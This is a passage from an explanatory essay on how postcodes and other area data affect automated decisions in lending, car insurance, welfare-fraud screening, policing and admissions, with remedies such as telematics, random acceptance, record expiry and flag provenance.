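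The argument against these bans doesn't easily apply to postcodes. A credit report is evidence about the applicant herself, while a postcode determines which group average the formula uses. Without the postcode, a lender replaces the average for her district with the average for everyone. That is a less precise guess, so *w*, the weight on her own record, rises slightly. In the example of areas X and Y, the change would be tiny because only 1.4% of the variation in defaults lay between the areas.

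Removing the postcode less clearly helps someone with no credit record. The lender has no individual evidence about her, so it may rely more on her age or sex, if the law lets it. A reliable person from a low-risk district would also lose the one thing in her favour. Friedberg and colleagues describe studies of a related policy, which stopped employers from asking about criminal records on the first application form. The studies found that callbacks and employment fell for Black workers, apparently because employers guessed who had a record. A postcode ban could have a similar effect if decision-makers could still guess from a name.

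### Driving data and payment records

An organisation should have less need to judge a person by her neighbours' conduct when it knows more about her own. Car insurers can measure conduct with *telematics*, a device or phone app that records how far, when and how someone drives.

Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, tested whether telematics could replace age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory. They used 100,000 artificial policies modelled on a Canadian insurer's records, then repeated the analysis on the insurer's real data. For each trait, they checked whether it could still predict claims that the driving data had missed. Age, sex and marital status became much less useful. Territory also lost most of its influence in the artificial data, but it lost much less in the real data.

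The real records deserve more weight, because the artificial policies were evidently easier to predict. In the artificial data, a complex model had an error score 22% lower than a simpler one, but in the real data the difference was only 1%. It also makes sense that territory would remain useful, because telematics can't record how many thieves live nearby or what a local garage charges.

Only about 10% to 15% of the insurer's customers had chosen telematics. They tended to be technology enthusiasts or young and high-risk drivers looking for a discount, so the results may not hold for everyone else. In an American survey, 80% of 1,005 insurance customers said they would share driving data for a personalised product. Agreeing in a survey is easier for people than letting an insurer track their car, and a device that records routes can reveal where a driver lives, works and worships. If careful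 drivers share their data to get discounts, insurers may start to treat everyone who refuses as a bad risk.

Insurers can also add driving data while still pricing by address. Allstate's tracking programme in Michigan could raise an especially bad driver's premium by up to 40%. According to The Markup, moving from a mostly white area to a mostly Black one also raised the location part of the price by 40% on average.

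In lending, the equivalent is a person's payment history, which young people and recent immigrants often lack. According to Kumar and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission acknowledged in 2016 that other data could help people who pay their rent on time but have no credit history. Rent payments are a good substitute for a postcode because they concern the applicant's own reliability. Other "alternative data" can bring the problem back. The lender Upstart used information about applicants' education, and several senators objected that this could discriminate against minorities.

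### Accepting and inspecting some people at random

Better inputs don't help a lender learn about people it never accepts. To learn about them, it could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it would normally refuse 4,000 people a year and lends to 200 of them, chosen at random. When it retrains its model, it counts each of the 200 as 20 people, so that the data represent everyone who applied.

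At the earlier figures of £100 earned on a repaid loan and £1,000 lost on a default, the test loans would lose £6,400 if 12% of these applicants defaulted. If only 6% did, the loans would make £6,800, and the lender would learn that it had been turning away profitable business. It would expect 24 defaults in the first case and 12 in the second, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two rates apart. Comparing many districts would take far more loans. Defaults also harm the borrowers, so the lender should keep the loans small and exclude people who clearly can't afford them.

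The evidence for random acceptance is mostly mathematical, but the Mexican bank that set interest rates by lottery for 144,000 customers shows that lenders can run experiments on this scale. Welfare offices could likewise choose some people to investigate at random. If 3% of recipients break the rules, 1,000 random checks would find about 30 cases, enough for a fair estimate of the citywide rate but not of each district's. The drawback is that officials would question many people they have no reason to suspect, though they wouldn't choose them by neighbourhood.

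Amsterdam's experience suggests why an unbiased comparison matters. The city built a welfare-fraud model with only 15 inputs, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register, and revised it after tests found bias. In a pilot from April to August 2023, the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the city's analysis of bias was inconclusive, according to Openresearch.amsterdam. The Rainforest Journalism Fund says the city eventually scrapped the model because some biases remained, including one against women. A model that passes in testing can still fail on new applicants, and the people it flags are a poor sample for identifying those it should have flagged but didn't.

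### Correcting for where the police looked

If the police had a record of every patrol, they could weaken their feedback loop by discarding some discovered crimes from the data, as Ensign and colleagues did in simulations. SoundThinking's software already keeps such a record, logging where officers went, for how long and what they did there. It also gives each patrol a 15-minute timer and temporarily blocks boxes that officers have just visited, which spreads patrols around.

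Einarsson and colleagues question whether the correction applies to inputs that don't come from police activity, such as weather or the location of shops selling alcohol. These inputs can't create the loop by themselves, but using them can still lead to disproportionate patrols in minority neighbourhoods. A police force would therefore need to check both its crime data and its other inputs.

### Deleting old records

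Expiry dates on records limit how long one decision can affect the next. The evidence on deleting debt records is mixed, with better results in Sweden than in the United States or Chile. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that American bans on credit checks had larger effects than removing a bankruptcy because the bans hid all negative information, including missed payments and court judgments.

Deleting an old refusal or an unproven suspicion should do less damage than deleting a default, because refusals and suspicions contain less information about the person. An expiry date on refusals based on a postcode also stops an old address from counting against people indefinitely after they move.

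In policing, deleting old crime records can make matters worse by speeding up the feedback loop. Deletion can also destroy evidence needed to investigate unequal treatment. To preserve that evidence, an organisation could hide expired records from the staff and models that make decisions, but keep a sealed copy for auditors and people who later want to complain.

### Recording where a flag came from

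A useful flag would show who created it, when, on what evidence and whether anyone confirmed it. For a credit refusal, it might record that the applicant had no missed payments and fell short because of points deducted for her area. A landlord who saw this could avoid counting her postcode a second time.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the problem with omitting such notes. According to Amnesty International, when the tax authority's model flagged someone as a fraud risk, an official had to review the case by hand without being told the reason. Without a reason, an official can't tell whether the flag reflects a suspicious document or a crude generalisation, and may assume that it is justified.

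It is less certain whether notes would change decisions. For *The art of deciding with data*, Kiviat (2019) interviewed 57 American hiring professionals about how they used credit reports, which gave them numbers without context. More context might help an applicant whose debts came from an illness, but it would also give a prejudiced employer more information to use against applicants. A note that mentions a poor area could reveal the postcode to someone who would never have seen it otherwise. It would be safer to tell the recipient how much of a score came from group averages, and to give the details only to the applicant and auditors.

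### Letting people contest a flag

People can contest a flag only if they know about it, so the first step is to tell them, which the Dutch tax authority generally failed to do. In a 2010 survey cited by Friedberg and colleagues, most American firms that checked credit let candidates explain negative information. This gives some protection against errors, but it favours confident and articulate people and does nothing for applicants whom the employer never contacts.

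A postcode is also unusually hard to contest. Someone can't disprove her district's default rate the way she can prove she paid a bill, and the rate may well be correct. Her only good argument is that it shouldn't count against her, and for that she needs a reviewer who can look at her own record and override the score. The reviewer's decision should then be added to the data for the next model and sent to everyone who received the original flag. Otherwise the system will keep repeating the mistake.

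### When area data helps poorer places

Removing area data can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. US homeowners pay property tax in proportion to the value a local assessor puts on their home. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) reports that adding census data about the neighbourhood, excluding race and ethnicity, to the models that estimate these values made assessments more accurate overall. Assessed values fell on average in areas where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and tended to fall in low-income areas and rise in richer ones.

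Area data worked well here because a house's price depends on its surroundings, and because assessments without it were too high in poorer places. Banning it would have left residents there with larger tax bills. The purpose of a decision therefore matters as much as the input. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) similarly accepts ZIP codes as a guide to flood risk but not to whether a university applicant deserves a place.

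Some universities use postcodes to make lower offers to applicants from disadvantaged areas, a practice called *contextual admissions*, because they believe the same grades take more effort or talent to achieve there. Nobody gets a worse offer because of their postcode, but places are limited, so someone else may miss out.

Area measures are still poor at identifying disadvantaged individuals. In Jerrim's study of English children, 38% of those Acorn would flag came from low-income families, compared with 48% of those who would be flagged by their own history of free school meals. For every 1,000 children, switching from Acorn to free school meals would miss four more from low-income families but wrongly flag 88 fewer. Where a university can't verify a family's circumstances, as with many applicants from abroad, the address may be the best information it has.

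The error matters less when the help goes to a place. A flood barrier or a better-funded school serves everyone nearby, so a council that uses area data to choose the location doesn't have to guess which residents are poor.
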